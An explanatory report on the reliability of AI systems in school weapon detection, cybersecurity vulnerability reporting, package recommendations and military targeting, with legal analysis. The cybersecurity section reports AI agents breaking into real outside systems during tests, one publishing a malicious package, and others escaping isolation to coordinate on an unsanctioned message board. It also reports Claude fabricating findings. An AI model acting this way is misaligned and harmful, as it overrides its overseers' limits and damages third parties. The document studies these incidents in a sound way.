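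On 17 November 2026, Allen and three friends whom police also searched sued Omnilert, the county, its board of education, and individual school and police officials, alleging negligence, false imprisonment and unlawful searches. *Students sue Baltimore County schools after AI weapons detection mistook chips* (Griffith, 2026) quotes their complaint that officials "unleashed this technology on their own students with no standards or protocols". The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or anything similar until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff. The district is standing by the system, according to TMZ's *Baltimore School District Stands by A.I. Gun Detection System After Doritos Mix-Up* (2026).

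Omnilert can argue, on causation, that its false alert did no harm until the principal revived it. That defence is weaker against a complaint that the design of the notifications made a cancellation easy to miss. The district is open to the same complaint, because it let staff rely on text messages when an available app would have shown everyone the alert in the same format. The district has accepted the inspector general's recommendations, which include using the app, reviewing how many people receive alerts (15 did that evening, ten of them from the police) and training twice a year.

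### Why most alerts are false when guns are rare

The students' complaint says that more than 99% of the alerts in Baltimore County's schools were false. Matthews points out that the inspector general's figures are more complicated. Omnilert's staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the district over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. So out of 10,000 flagged objects, about 400 reached the district and fewer than four required a call to the police. Some of the others were replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so they shouldn't all be counted as errors.

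Even an excellent detector will produce mostly false alarms if it searches for something rare enough. The share of alarms that are correct depends on *r*, the proportion of scans with a gun; *d*, the proportion of those guns that the system detects; and *f*, the proportion of scans without a gun that set off an alarm.

share of alerts that are right = (r × d) ÷ (r × d + (1 − r) × f)

In a hypothetical group of schools, two of the 1.8 million scans run each year involve a gun. The detector catches 95% of guns and correctly clears 99.999% of harmless scans, which means one false alarm per 100,000. On average, it produces 1.9 true alerts (2 × 0.95) and 18 false ones (1,800,000 ÷ 100,000) a year, so only about one alert in ten is correct.

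Better detection would hardly help, because even if the system caught every gun, there would be two true alerts and the same 18 false ones. Cutting false alarms to one per million scans would help much more, leaving 1.8 false alarms and making about half of all alerts correct. A vendor that advertises only its detection rate therefore omits the false alarm rate, which matters most to a student the system flags.

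Real false-alarm rates can be much higher than the one in the example. In *Schools Stick With Evolv After FTC Action*, Cera and Koppelman describe public records from Dorchester County, Maryland, which screens students with walk-through scanners made by Evolv. Over seven months the scanners raised 33,515 alerts in 145,460 scans, and staff confirmed 123 weapons, including knives. Nearly one scan in four raised an alert, and staff found a weapon in about one of every 272 alerts. The number of weapons that got through undetected is unknown. An affiliate of the article's publisher held Evolv shares, and the article is largely favourable to the company, so the publisher had little motive to make these numbers look bad.

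Rarity also affects how much confidence a system should express. The students allege that Omnilert's software gave the Kenwood image a 90% probability of showing a firearm. If the software were well calibrated, nine in ten images with that score would show one. The inspector general's figures make it doubtful that the software is well calibrated, but checking whether it is would require the scores for other alerts.

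### The Federal Trade Commission's case against Evolv

Schools get most of their information about weapon detectors' accuracy from the companies that sell them. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act when those companies' claims are deceptive. In November 2024 it brought a case against Evolv, which had scanners in more than 800 schools across 40 states. The scanners use low-frequency electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of objects people carry.

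The FTC challenged claims that Evolv's scanners would detect all weapons, ignore harmless personal items, beat metal detectors on accuracy and speed, and cut labour costs by 70%. Its main evidence was a trade-off between missed weapons and false alarms, which the advertising had hidden. In October 2022 a scanner reportedly missed a seven-inch knife that an attacker then used to stab a student at school. Officials raised the sensitivity, and the false alarm rate rose to 50%. In a passage quoted by the digital rights group EFF, the agency also called the difference between Evolv's "weapons detection" and a metal detector "solely a marketing distinction", because the scanners detect only metal.

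A second charge concerned a test report that Evolv had promoted as the work of a "fully independent third party". The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (Ferguson, 2024) summarises the allegation that Evolv helped to design the experiment, worked with the testing body to remove negative findings and sponsored lunches at its conferences. A school that could not test scanners itself would naturally have relied on such a report.

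Evolv settled without admitting or denying the allegations, so no court has ruled on them. The FTC's *Motion to Approve Proposed Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) contains the terms, which a judge approved on 5 December 2024. Evolv may make claims about detection, false alarms, speed, labour costs or testing only if the claims are not misleading and it already has "competent and reliable evidence" for them. Such evidence must come from objective work by qualified people, using methods their profession generally accepts as accurate.

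The order also gave some schools 60 days from receiving a notice to cancel their contracts. This right covered schools and districts that signed between 1 April 2022 and 30 June 2023, unless they had first run a pilot of at least 30 days, had bought 15 or more scanners, or had added scanners more than 45 days after first using them. Presumably these excluded buyers had more chance to discover the product's limits. That reasoning works for false alarms, which staff see every morning, but works poorly for missed guns, because a school could run a month-long pilot without anyone bringing in a gun. The safety director of one California district had law enforcement professionals carry weapons through the scanners to address this problem, but the order does not require such a test for the exclusion to apply.

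Even this limited remedy divided the commissioners. In 2021 the Supreme Court had held that the section of the FTC Act the agency used here allows injunctions but not refunds. Holyoak (2024), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, argued that releasing schools from future payments rewrites their contracts and amounts to a refund. Ferguson thought the provision was "on the very edge" of the agency's authority but lawful, because it only stopped Evolv from enforcing contracts it had won through deception and returned no money already paid. On either view, FTC action under this section offers little to schools and nothing to a student harmed by a scanner's failure.

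### What has happened since

Evolv estimated that the schools with a right to cancel accounted for about 4% of its annual recurring revenue, and Cera and Koppelman found little sign that many of them would do so. Evolv's interim chief executive said the inquiry was about "past marketing language", according to TipRanks. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv Expands Weapons Detection Footprint as Customers Embrace Broader Security Platform* (2026) reports that the company added 70 customers in the second quarter of 2026. SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv eXpedite Receives DHS SAFETY Act Designation Alongside Evolv Express* (2026) reports that Evolv's scanners also had a federal anti-terrorism designation by June. The designation limits a seller's liability for claims arising from terrorism, so it would not cover an ordinary false alarm.

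Other companies' products have continued to fail. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (November 2026) reported that Hempfield Area High School had switched off a system called Wi-AI after it repeatedly mistook everyday items for guns. Hempfield was one of several Pennsylvania schools that had agreed to help train the system, so the developer was, in effect, still testing it while it was being used on students.

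### Honest claims without a minimum accuracy

The FTC's approach is useful because it applies to any product, needs no new statute and does not require the agency to decide how accurate a scanner should be. Texas reached a settlement with a medical software company on a similar basis. But a company can comply with an order like Evolv's by making a modest claim and proving it. A vendor could still advertise that its scanner misses four knives in ten and stops one student in four for no reason, as long as good tests supported both numbers. The order would restrict a company that publishes no figures even less.

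Leaving the decision to the buyer works if the buyer suffers the consequences of a bad choice, as a warehouse owner does after buying a cheap burglar alarm. A school district pays for the weapon detector, but a false alarm or a missed gun will hurt its students, who don't choose the detector.

A legal minimum would be hard to write, though. It would have to cover both detection and false alarms, because a scanner that sounds for everybody detects every weapon and one that never sounds has no false alarms. An independent test would have to measure both rates at the sensitivity setting the school uses, with a realistic mix of bags and laptops. A more modest step would be to make vendors publish the two rates before a sale. Buyers could then use the formula above to estimate how many students they would stop for each weapon they found.

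Lawsuits may force some disclosure. GZERO Media's *An AI weapon detection system failed in Nashville* (2025) describes how Omnilert's system did not detect the gun of a student who killed a girl and injured another student at Antioch High School in January 2025. A student injured in the attack sued the company in May 2026, Matthews reports, alleging that it had not adequately disclosed how camera placement, lighting and distance limit what the system can detect. No court has ruled on that allegation either.

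### Whether a missed gun justifies the false alarms

Companies that sell detectors, and many schools that buy them, reply that missing a gun is far worse than a false alarm. Omnilert's stated purpose is to spot a visible gun before anyone fires it, which gives a school more time to respond. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) mentions a district where a detection system identified six real firearms.

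The strength of this reply depends on what happens after an alert. In the invented example there are about 9.5 false alerts for each true one, so responding to all of them is worthwhile only if the average benefit of a true alert is more than 9.5 times the average harm of a false one. That is easy to believe if the response is a bag search at the door, since a false alarm then causes a student a minute's delay and some embarrassment. But if officers respond with their guns drawn, they might shoot a child who reaches into a pocket, and nobody has measured the chance of that. The benefit is also smaller than it first appears, since many guns that students bring to school are never fired there, and detecting one does not always make anyone safer. Cera and Koppelman mention a school in Pittsburgh where Evolv's scanner flagged a gun and staff still failed to confiscate it.

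Schools usually have to choose whether to check an alert before sending armed officers. At Kenwood the check took two minutes and got the right answer. Suppose a similar check in the invented example removed 17 of the 18 false alerts and kept the true ones. Police would then respond to about two real guns and one harmless student, but they would arrive two minutes later. People could die in those two minutes if someone is about to shoot, so there is a case for alerting officers at once and having them wait nearby. But the serious harm that a missed gun could cause is mainly a reason to use a sensitive detector, and it does little to justify pointing guns at people over an unconfirmed alert.

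A month after the incident, Allen's grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had found him. His three friends had not set off an alert. *Omnilert Litigation*, in which the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law sets out the four students' case, recommends that dispatchers check an alert's status before sending anyone and tell officers when a call began with an AI system. It also recommends requiring officers to have grounds for suspecting each person they stop, so that standing next to someone in a flagged image would not be enough.

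## Cybersecurity: invented vulnerabilities and false reports by AI agents

Most alerts that computer security teams get are false because real attacks are rare. But when an AI system claims to have found a *vulnerability*, a software flaw that an attacker could use, an engineer can often test the claim by running the program.

Someone has to study a false report before dismissing it, which may delay work on a report of a real flaw. A false report can also prompt a harmful response, such as disconnecting a hospital's server or changing code that was already correct. A false assurance that a system is clean can leave a real attack undetected.

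### What invented reports cost the curl project

The curl project has published unusually detailed figures on false reports. Its free software transfers data over the internet and has more than twenty billion installations, in phones, cars and servers. In 2019 the project began to offer a bug bounty, a cash reward for reporting a genuine vulnerability, and by July 2025 it had paid over 90,000 dollars for 81 of them. That month its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* (2025) that about 20% of the year's reports were "AI slop" and only about 5% of all reports had proved genuine. The 20% includes only reports that were recognisably the work of AI, and he suspected that AI had been used in others.

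Each report occupied three or four of the seven people on curl's security team for half an hour to three hours each, a total of 1.5 to 12 hours of work. Some members had only about three hours a week for the project. If one report in 20 was genuine, the team spent 30 to 240 hours reviewing reports for each real vulnerability.

The bounty rewarded guessing much as the tests that Kalai and colleagues criticised did, because senders earned money for a correct report and lost almost nothing for a wrong one. HackerOne, the platform that handled the reports, lowers the reputation of people who submit bad ones, but they can open a new account. Some people suggested charging a fee that curl would refund for proper reports, which would have worked like a penalty for wrong answers on a test. Stenberg thought this was too hostile for an open project.

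Stenberg also tried other remedies, according to LWN, a news site for open-source developers. A form asked reporters to declare any use of AI, but after three or four reports people stopped admitting to it. Bans failed because reports came from new accounts, and public shaming helped only a little. The form's failure is a bad sign for the British inspectorate's proposal that members of safety advisory groups declare their use of AI, although a police force has more to lose from a false declaration than an anonymous bounty hunter does. The curl project stopped paying for reports on 31 January 2026, as Stenberg (2026) announced in *The end of the curl bug-bounty*.

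The reports then improved much faster than Stenberg had expected. *High-Quality Chaos* (Stenberg, 2026) put the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities at 15 to 16% by April, slightly above its 2024 level, before the flood of false reports. Almost every report now involved AI. Ending the bounty may have deterred some of the worst reporters, but developers of more than two dozen other projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they saw the same trend. That supports his explanation in Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* that the reports improved mainly because the tools had improved.

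Better reports did not reduce the team's workload. In *The pressure*, Stenberg (2026) counted more than one report a day in May, compared with about two a week in mid-2025. If each report takes as long to handle as before, the team now spends less time per real vulnerability, roughly 10 to 80 hours, but its weekly total has risen from between 3 and 24 hours to between 10 and 84. The maintainers refused all vulnerability reports throughout July to recover. Since 26 October they have asked people to report less serious vulnerabilities in public, where volunteers can help to assess them. This gives attackers a little more time to use those flaws, but the project accepted the risk because its maintainers were overloaded.

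### The real flaws in PHP

In October 2026, AI-assisted research exposed two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found the first in August with an OpenAI model, during an audit OpenAI had paid for. Google's Wiz team said it found the flaws independently some weeks later. Calif used only generally available models and thought its knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the choice of model.

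PHP's developers had known about one of the flaws since an audit in 2024. Greig (2026) explains in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that their work on a fix kept stalling, partly because each possible repair risked breaking other software and partly because nobody knew how an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Whittaker (2026) reports in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* that Calif then built a working attack. The flaw was therefore dangerous, even though the developers had been right that no method was known.

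British and EU cyber agencies had already advised organisations to take systems offline when the PHP project released emergency fixes on 21 October. Constantin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says* that a day later German, Dutch and Japanese officials knew of no successful attack despite millions of attempts, and that Japanese banks had gone offline. By 28 October attackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network linked to the US government, according to Corvin (2026) in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*. Taking systems offline had looked like an overreaction before then, and Irei (2026) was still raising that possibility in December in *PHP2Shell postmortem*.

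The demonstration proved that the danger was real, but a bank had to decide whether to disconnect when nobody yet knew how quickly criminals would build their own attack.

### What running the program cannot settle

Security researchers usually back up a claim with a *reproducer*, a small program that triggers the flaw. Stenberg asks for one with every report. Writing one used to be among the hardest parts of the job, but AI tools now often produce good ones. Running a reproducer tests the claim on the software itself, so the result doesn't depend on how confident the report sounds.

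A reproducer shows that something happens, but people may still disagree about whether it is a vulnerability. In May 2026 curl received an analysis by Anthropic's Claude Mythos model that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. Stenberg (2026) wrote in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* that the curl team accepted one, of low severity. Of the other four, one was an ordinary bug and three described behaviour that curl's documentation already mentioned. The AI system had confirmed its own findings, so the "confirmed" label was weak evidence that they were vulnerabilities.

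A larger sample came in November, when Anthropic's scanning service for open-source software sent curl 45 claimed vulnerabilities. In Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner*, the verdicts were:

| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the scanner's 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified a real problem, but only 11% counted as vulnerabilities, which is what the scanner had reported them to be. The gap is partly explained by the project's recent decision to raise its threshold for calling something a vulnerability. The completely wrong finding was the most dangerous, because the suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it described. An engineer who trusted the scanner because of its 41 useful findings might have applied that repair too.

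The same service had found one of curl's worst flaws in years that September, and the team confirmed it within hours. Stenberg rejects the advice to ignore AI-written reports, because some of them describe real dangers to users. He says invented reports like those of 2025 have been "practically gone" since spring 2026.

Nobody can verify that software is safe by running it once. The May analysis stated "Zero memory-safety vulnerabilities found" and listed curl's handling of HTTP/2, a common web protocol, among the areas it covered. In August a researcher reported a memory-safety flaw in exactly that area. According to curl's *CVE-2026-18924* (2026), the flaw affected every version from 7.44.0 to 8.21.0, so it was in the code that Mythos had analysed. It was minor and needed an unusual combination of settings. The May statement was also strictly true, since it described what the analysis had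 found. But a manager who reads "zero found" as "there are none" will be wrong, and may not find out until there is an attack.

One example is enough to show that a flaw exists, but a claim that there are none covers every possible input. Mathematical proof can sometimes rule out a particular kind of error, but only under stated assumptions. An honest report of an ordinary scan lists what the system examined, the methods it used and how well it detected known flaws.

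Attribution, the question of who carried out an attack, has no decisive test. Investigators infer the answer from traces such as servers, working hours and pieces of code, all of which different groups can share or imitate. A confident but wrong answer from an AI system could lead a government to retaliate against the wrong country. Human analysts make such mistakes too, but a written assessment should at least let another analyst see which evidence supports each step.

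### An espionage campaign that relied on Claude

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic attributed a series of intrusions to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about thirty organisations, using Claude for most of the work, and succeeded against a few. Anthropic expressed high confidence in the attribution but did not publish the technical traces outsiders would need to check it.

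Claude misled the attackers as well. Anthropic found that it "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data", for example by reporting login details that did not work or presenting public information as a discovery. The attackers had to check its claims, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

That obstacle gave the victims some protection, but the protection is unlikely to last. An attacker can quickly check whether a password works, and the improvement in the reports sent to curl suggests how far reliability can rise within a few months. A company that uses AI to investigate an intrusion has a harder job, because it may have no equally quick way to check a claim that the intruder has left.

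### Invented names that somebody can make real

Invented software packages were an early warning of the problem. In *We Have a Package for You!* (2025), Spracklen and colleagues had 16 language models write 576,000 Python and JavaScript code samples, then checked the recommended packages against lists of real ones. On average, 5.2% of the packages recommended by commercial models and 21.7% of those recommended by open models did not exist. In total, the models invented more than 205,000 different package names.

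The invented package names were often predictable. The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented package and ran each ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. A criminal could register a recurring name and publish harmful code under it, and the next programmer to follow the model's advice would install that code.

The five models in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* had rates of roughly 4% to 5%, much better than the open models in the earlier study but only slightly better than the average for its commercial models. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but it suggests that progress here has been slower than in vulnerability reports.

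Looking up a package name in the public register exposes an invented name only until someone registers it. After that, the lookup finds a package, and the false recommendation appears correct. Unlike the invented West Ham match, an invented package can become real, because anyone can publish one under that name. Programmers therefore have to check who publishes the package and whether it is the one the task needs. Companies can also limit their staff to an approved list of packages.

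### Agents that act on a false premise

The systems discussed so far gave their output to a person, who could reject it. An AI *agent* takes a series of actions by itself, so a false premise can do harm before anyone reads a report. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet.

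The original falsehood came from the people who set up the tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic still judged the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning contrary to what the developer intended, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 put a malicious package in a public software repository. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

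Whether the model was misinformed or reckless makes little difference to the owners of the systems, who had not agreed to any test. Anthropic was both developer and deployer, and it controlled the instructions and the network connection. Checking before each test that the models cannot reach the internet is a small burden compared with the harm of a break-in, so under Learned Hand's formula it looks like a precaution a careful company would take. Training a model to stop when a target might be real is a useful second safeguard, but it depends on the model's judgment, which failed here.

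California's suit against OpenAI may show how a court treats a comparable failure. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security evaluation. The state sued on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times. Foreseeability matters because a duty of care covers only foreseeable harm.

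OpenAI could answer that nobody would have predicted these particular events. The evaluator METR found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 had joined the attack. But courts in negligence cases generally ask whether the defendant could foresee the kind of harm, not every step leading to it. A company that tests whether agents can break into computers has good reason to expect a break-in if they escape the test. Other developers' incidents make the same harm easier to foresee in later tests, though those that became known after July are weak evidence of what OpenAI should have expected at the time.

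The suit is a less direct test of responsibility for false beliefs. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored, which is different from mistaking a real company for a simulated one. A ruling on safeguards would still matter in both cases, because effective isolation prevents the harm whatever the agents believe.

Before California sued, the law professor Ryan Calo told Axios, in *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, that courts were unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers if they saw the technology as socially useful. Claimants would then have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards. Another law professor, Anat Lior, pointed out that a court can sometimes infer fault from the circumstances without knowing how the system reached its decision. That inference seems to fit a break-in from a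 test that was supposed to be isolated.

### What European law requires of security findings

Three EU laws cover parts of this field, but none sets a minimum accuracy for an AI system's security findings. The AI Act comes closest because it imposes accuracy duties on high-risk systems, including safety components of critical infrastructure. Under recital 55, however, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not count as safety components. Recitals are not binding, but they guide how courts interpret a law. A tool that only monitors a power company's network for intruders will therefore probably fall outside the accuracy duties, while an AI system that monitors water pressure may be subject to them.

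The Act's reason is that safety components directly protect physical infrastructure or people. That distinction is hard to defend when an intruder can shut down a power station through a computer network. But it spares security teams a lengthy approval process for tools they must update constantly, and an outdated detector could be worse than an imperfect new one.

The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products with digital elements, including software that companies sell. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or other remedy becoming available. Severe security incidents have similar deadlines, with a month for the final report.

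The duty applies only if there is "reliable evidence" that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. This standard sets no error rate for the tool that found the vulnerability. Server records that show the attack would meet it, but an unsupported statement from a language model presumably would not. The 24-hour deadline leaves little time for checking, and manufacturers risk a fine if they report late, so cautious ones will tend to report doubtful cases.

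From December 2027 the same law will also require manufacturers that find a vulnerability in a component, including an open-source one, to report it to whoever maintains the component. This could bring curl even more reports, many of them from AI scanners. The law does not require manufacturers to attach a reproducer, so volunteers would have to do much of the work of verifying the reports.

The NIS2 directive applies to organisations in important sectors such as energy, banking and health. Their managers must approve the organisation's cybersecurity measures, oversee how staff carry them out and take training. National law must make it possible to hold managers liable for breaches. The cybersecurity measures must include procedures for assessing whether the organisation's protections work. NIS2 also encourages the use of AI to detect attacks, without specifying how reliable it must be.

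A regulator can enforce the duty to assess effectiveness. A hospital board that buys an AI monitoring tool and never tests it against simulated attacks will struggle to show that it knows whether the tool works. A board that runs such tests, records missed attacks and false alarms, and keeps a second means of detection has a much better defence, even if the tool later reports that an infected network is clean.

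## Military use: reliability as a limit on autonomous weapons

European law holds the managers of a hospital or power company responsible for whether their security tools work, but armed forces mostly set their own standards. In the United States, how reliable an AI system must be before it can choose whom to attack became a public dispute in early 2026. Anthropic refused to let the Department of Defense use Claude in *fully autonomous weapons*, which select and attack targets without further human action once someone activates them. The department, which the Trump administration also calls the Department of War, then tried to cut the company off from military work.

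### What each side demanded

The most detailed public account of the dispute between Anthropic and the U.S. defence department is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which draws on emails between the two. American defence and intelligence agencies had been using Claude since 2024, and the terms for military work had always barred lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. These limits were purely contractual, because Anthropic could not see what the department asked the model or block a use. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two.

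Anthropic's main reason for the limit on weapons was that "frontier AI systems are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", as its chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He did not oppose such weapons in principle and wrote that they might prove critical to national defence. He said that he had offered to work with the department to make the models more reliable, but that it had not accepted. His objection to mass surveillance was mostly about civil liberties and outdated law, so better models would not remove it.

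The statement gives no error rate and does not describe the tests behind this judgment. An outsider therefore can't tell how far Claude falls short of the necessary reliability, or what result would have persuaded Anthropic to lift the limit.

The defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei on 24 February. According to the court, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that no supplier would hold a veto over the department. This argument about who decides would apply equally if everyone agreed that the model was unreliable.

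### The blacklisting and the two court rulings

Hegseth gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, threatening otherwise to designate it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats were contradictory, since one labelled the company a danger to national security while the other labelled Claude essential to national security.

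Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using its technology, with a six-month phase-out for some. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company. The formal paperwork followed on 3 March and relied on a memo by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating the contract. Michael described Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases, and warned that Anthropic could disable or alter it during a military operation.

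Anthropic cited Claude's unpredictability as a reason to keep it out of autonomous weapons, while the department cited it as a reason to keep Anthropic out of its systems. The government later conceded in court that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. That weakened its case against Anthropic, but it also means that any model that replaces Claude will raise the same concern.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two statutes. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for the company on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had no articulable basis for suspecting sabotage. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other statute, 2–1. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds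 Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), this ruling supports restrictions on the military's own use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, which listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree.

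Neither ruling decides how reliable a model must be before the military may put it in a weapon. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported that Judge Gregory Katsas worried at the appeal hearing in May that "the model is still unpredictable", but he raised this as a reason to let the department exclude a supplier.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

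The department already has a rule on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. It requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) explains that a person must assess the surroundings and decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, with appropriate care and in line with the law of war, but need not approve each shot. A commander could, for example, check that an area contains no civilian radar and then release a drone to find and destroy any radar there during the next hour, leaving the drone to choose the targets.

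The directive therefore allows a kind of weapon for which Anthropic would not supply Claude. When the department released the current version in January 2023, Michael Horowitz, a department official, told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

The directive relies on testing and review. Developers must verify the hardware and software and test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. They must minimize the likelihood and consequences of unintended attacks, and test again if the system changes, for instance through machine learning. Senior officials review most autonomous weapons before development and again before the forces receive them, though the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The directive sets no maximum error rate, so the reviewing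 officials decide what counts as "appropriate" reliability.

A language model that summarises intelligence at a headquarters most likely falls outside these rules, because it is not a weapon system. A model that proposes targets is harder to classify. If it is built into a weapon that attacks only what a person has selected, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous, so the testing requirements apply but the senior review generally does not. If the same model runs on an analyst's computer and a pilot later attacks the target it proposed, the directive probably does not apply to the model.

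That gap matters more in practice than the dispute over autonomous weapons. In April the Congressional Research Service wrote that the department was not publicly known to use Claude, or any comparable model, inside such a weapon. But Amodei lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing military uses, and Anthropic did not object to them. Fox News reports that the US military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in its conflict with Iran and says that humans make the final decisions. If an AI summary wrongly places a militia in an occupied apartment block, a human may base the final decision on that falsehood.

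The directive is due to change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth in a letter what would protect troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment. The deadline passed in early September, but no new version appears to have been published, so the 2023 version seems to remain in force. Meanwhile, the Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command under near-term deadlines set by an internal memo (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

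### False outputs under the law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies to every attack, whatever software helped to plan it. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do "everything feasible" to verify that the target is military. If they are unsure whether a person is a civilian, they must treat that person as one. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military. The United States has not joined the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

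Suppose a model proposes 100 targets and 95 of them are correct. A commander who attacks all 100 without checking should expect to hit five wrong ones. If analysts check each proposal against new drone footage and find four of the five errors, one remains. If they check only against a summary that the same model wrote from the same reports, they may find none, because the summary can repeat the model's errors. Similarly, nobody at West Midlands Police caught the invented football match by rereading the plan that cited it.

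How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances. Troops under fire may have only seconds to decide and no drone to check the target, whereas a headquarters planning a strike for the next day can usually consult a second source. The duty to verify applies to each attack, so a system's good average accuracy does not excuse skipping a check that was available.

Courts judge the decision by the standard of a *reasonable commander*, asking what a reasonably well-informed person in the same position would have concluded from the information available at the time. This standard protects a commander who checked properly and was still misled. It gives less protection to one who had seen test results showing that the model invents locations, because a reasonable commander would take those results into account.

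*Command responsibility* makes commanders criminally liable for war crimes by their subordinates if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. A model's false output does not trigger the doctrine by itself, because the model is not a subordinate and the output is not a crime. The doctrine becomes relevant if, for example, officers deliberately attack people they know to be civilians and use the model's output as an excuse, while their commander ignores reports of the deaths.

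A commander's liability also depends on how the knowledge test is worded. The statute of the International Criminal Court uses "should have known", which makes it harder for a commander to avoid liability by never asking. Protocol I requires that the commander had information pointing to the crime. A commander who receives no error reports is therefore better protected under Protocol I than one who does, which discourages measuring a system's reliability.

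Prosecutors must prove intent or knowledge for most war crimes, so carelessness that would make a surveyor liable to a house buyer may not be enough to convict an officer. The state may owe compensation if the attack broke the law, but a family whose home was destroyed after a reasonable mistake may be unable to hold anyone liable.

### Why the EU AI Act excludes military systems

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a public body or a private company uses them. The Act's accuracy and human oversight duties, which cover some systems that sort job applications, therefore don't apply to a system used only for military targeting.

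The recitals of the EU AI Act give two main reasons for excluding military systems: the EU treaties leave national security to the member states, which limits the Union's power to legislate, and international law is the more appropriate framework for AI systems used in connection with lethal force. A practical argument is that public documentation of a weapon's weaknesses would help an enemy.

The reference to international law is only partly convincing. The law of armed conflict requires a commander to verify a target but, unlike the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, it does not require a developer to measure accuracy, keep logs or tell the user how the system fails. Without that information, a commander will find it harder to decide which outputs need checking. Secrecy justifies withholding test results from the public, but a government could require developers to give them to the armed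 forces and to an inspector with security clearance.

A further objection to the national security exclusion is that "national security" can cover domestic surveillance as well as war. The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion somewhat. If an intelligence agency passes its system to an ordinary police force for criminal investigations, the Act applies to that use, but outsiders may struggle to find out about it.

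### The Geneva talks in November 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a Peruvian diplomat proposed 15 days of negotiations in each of the next two years, leading to a draft treaty by 2028. Support looked broad, as 163 countries had voted for a UN resolution in October (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*).

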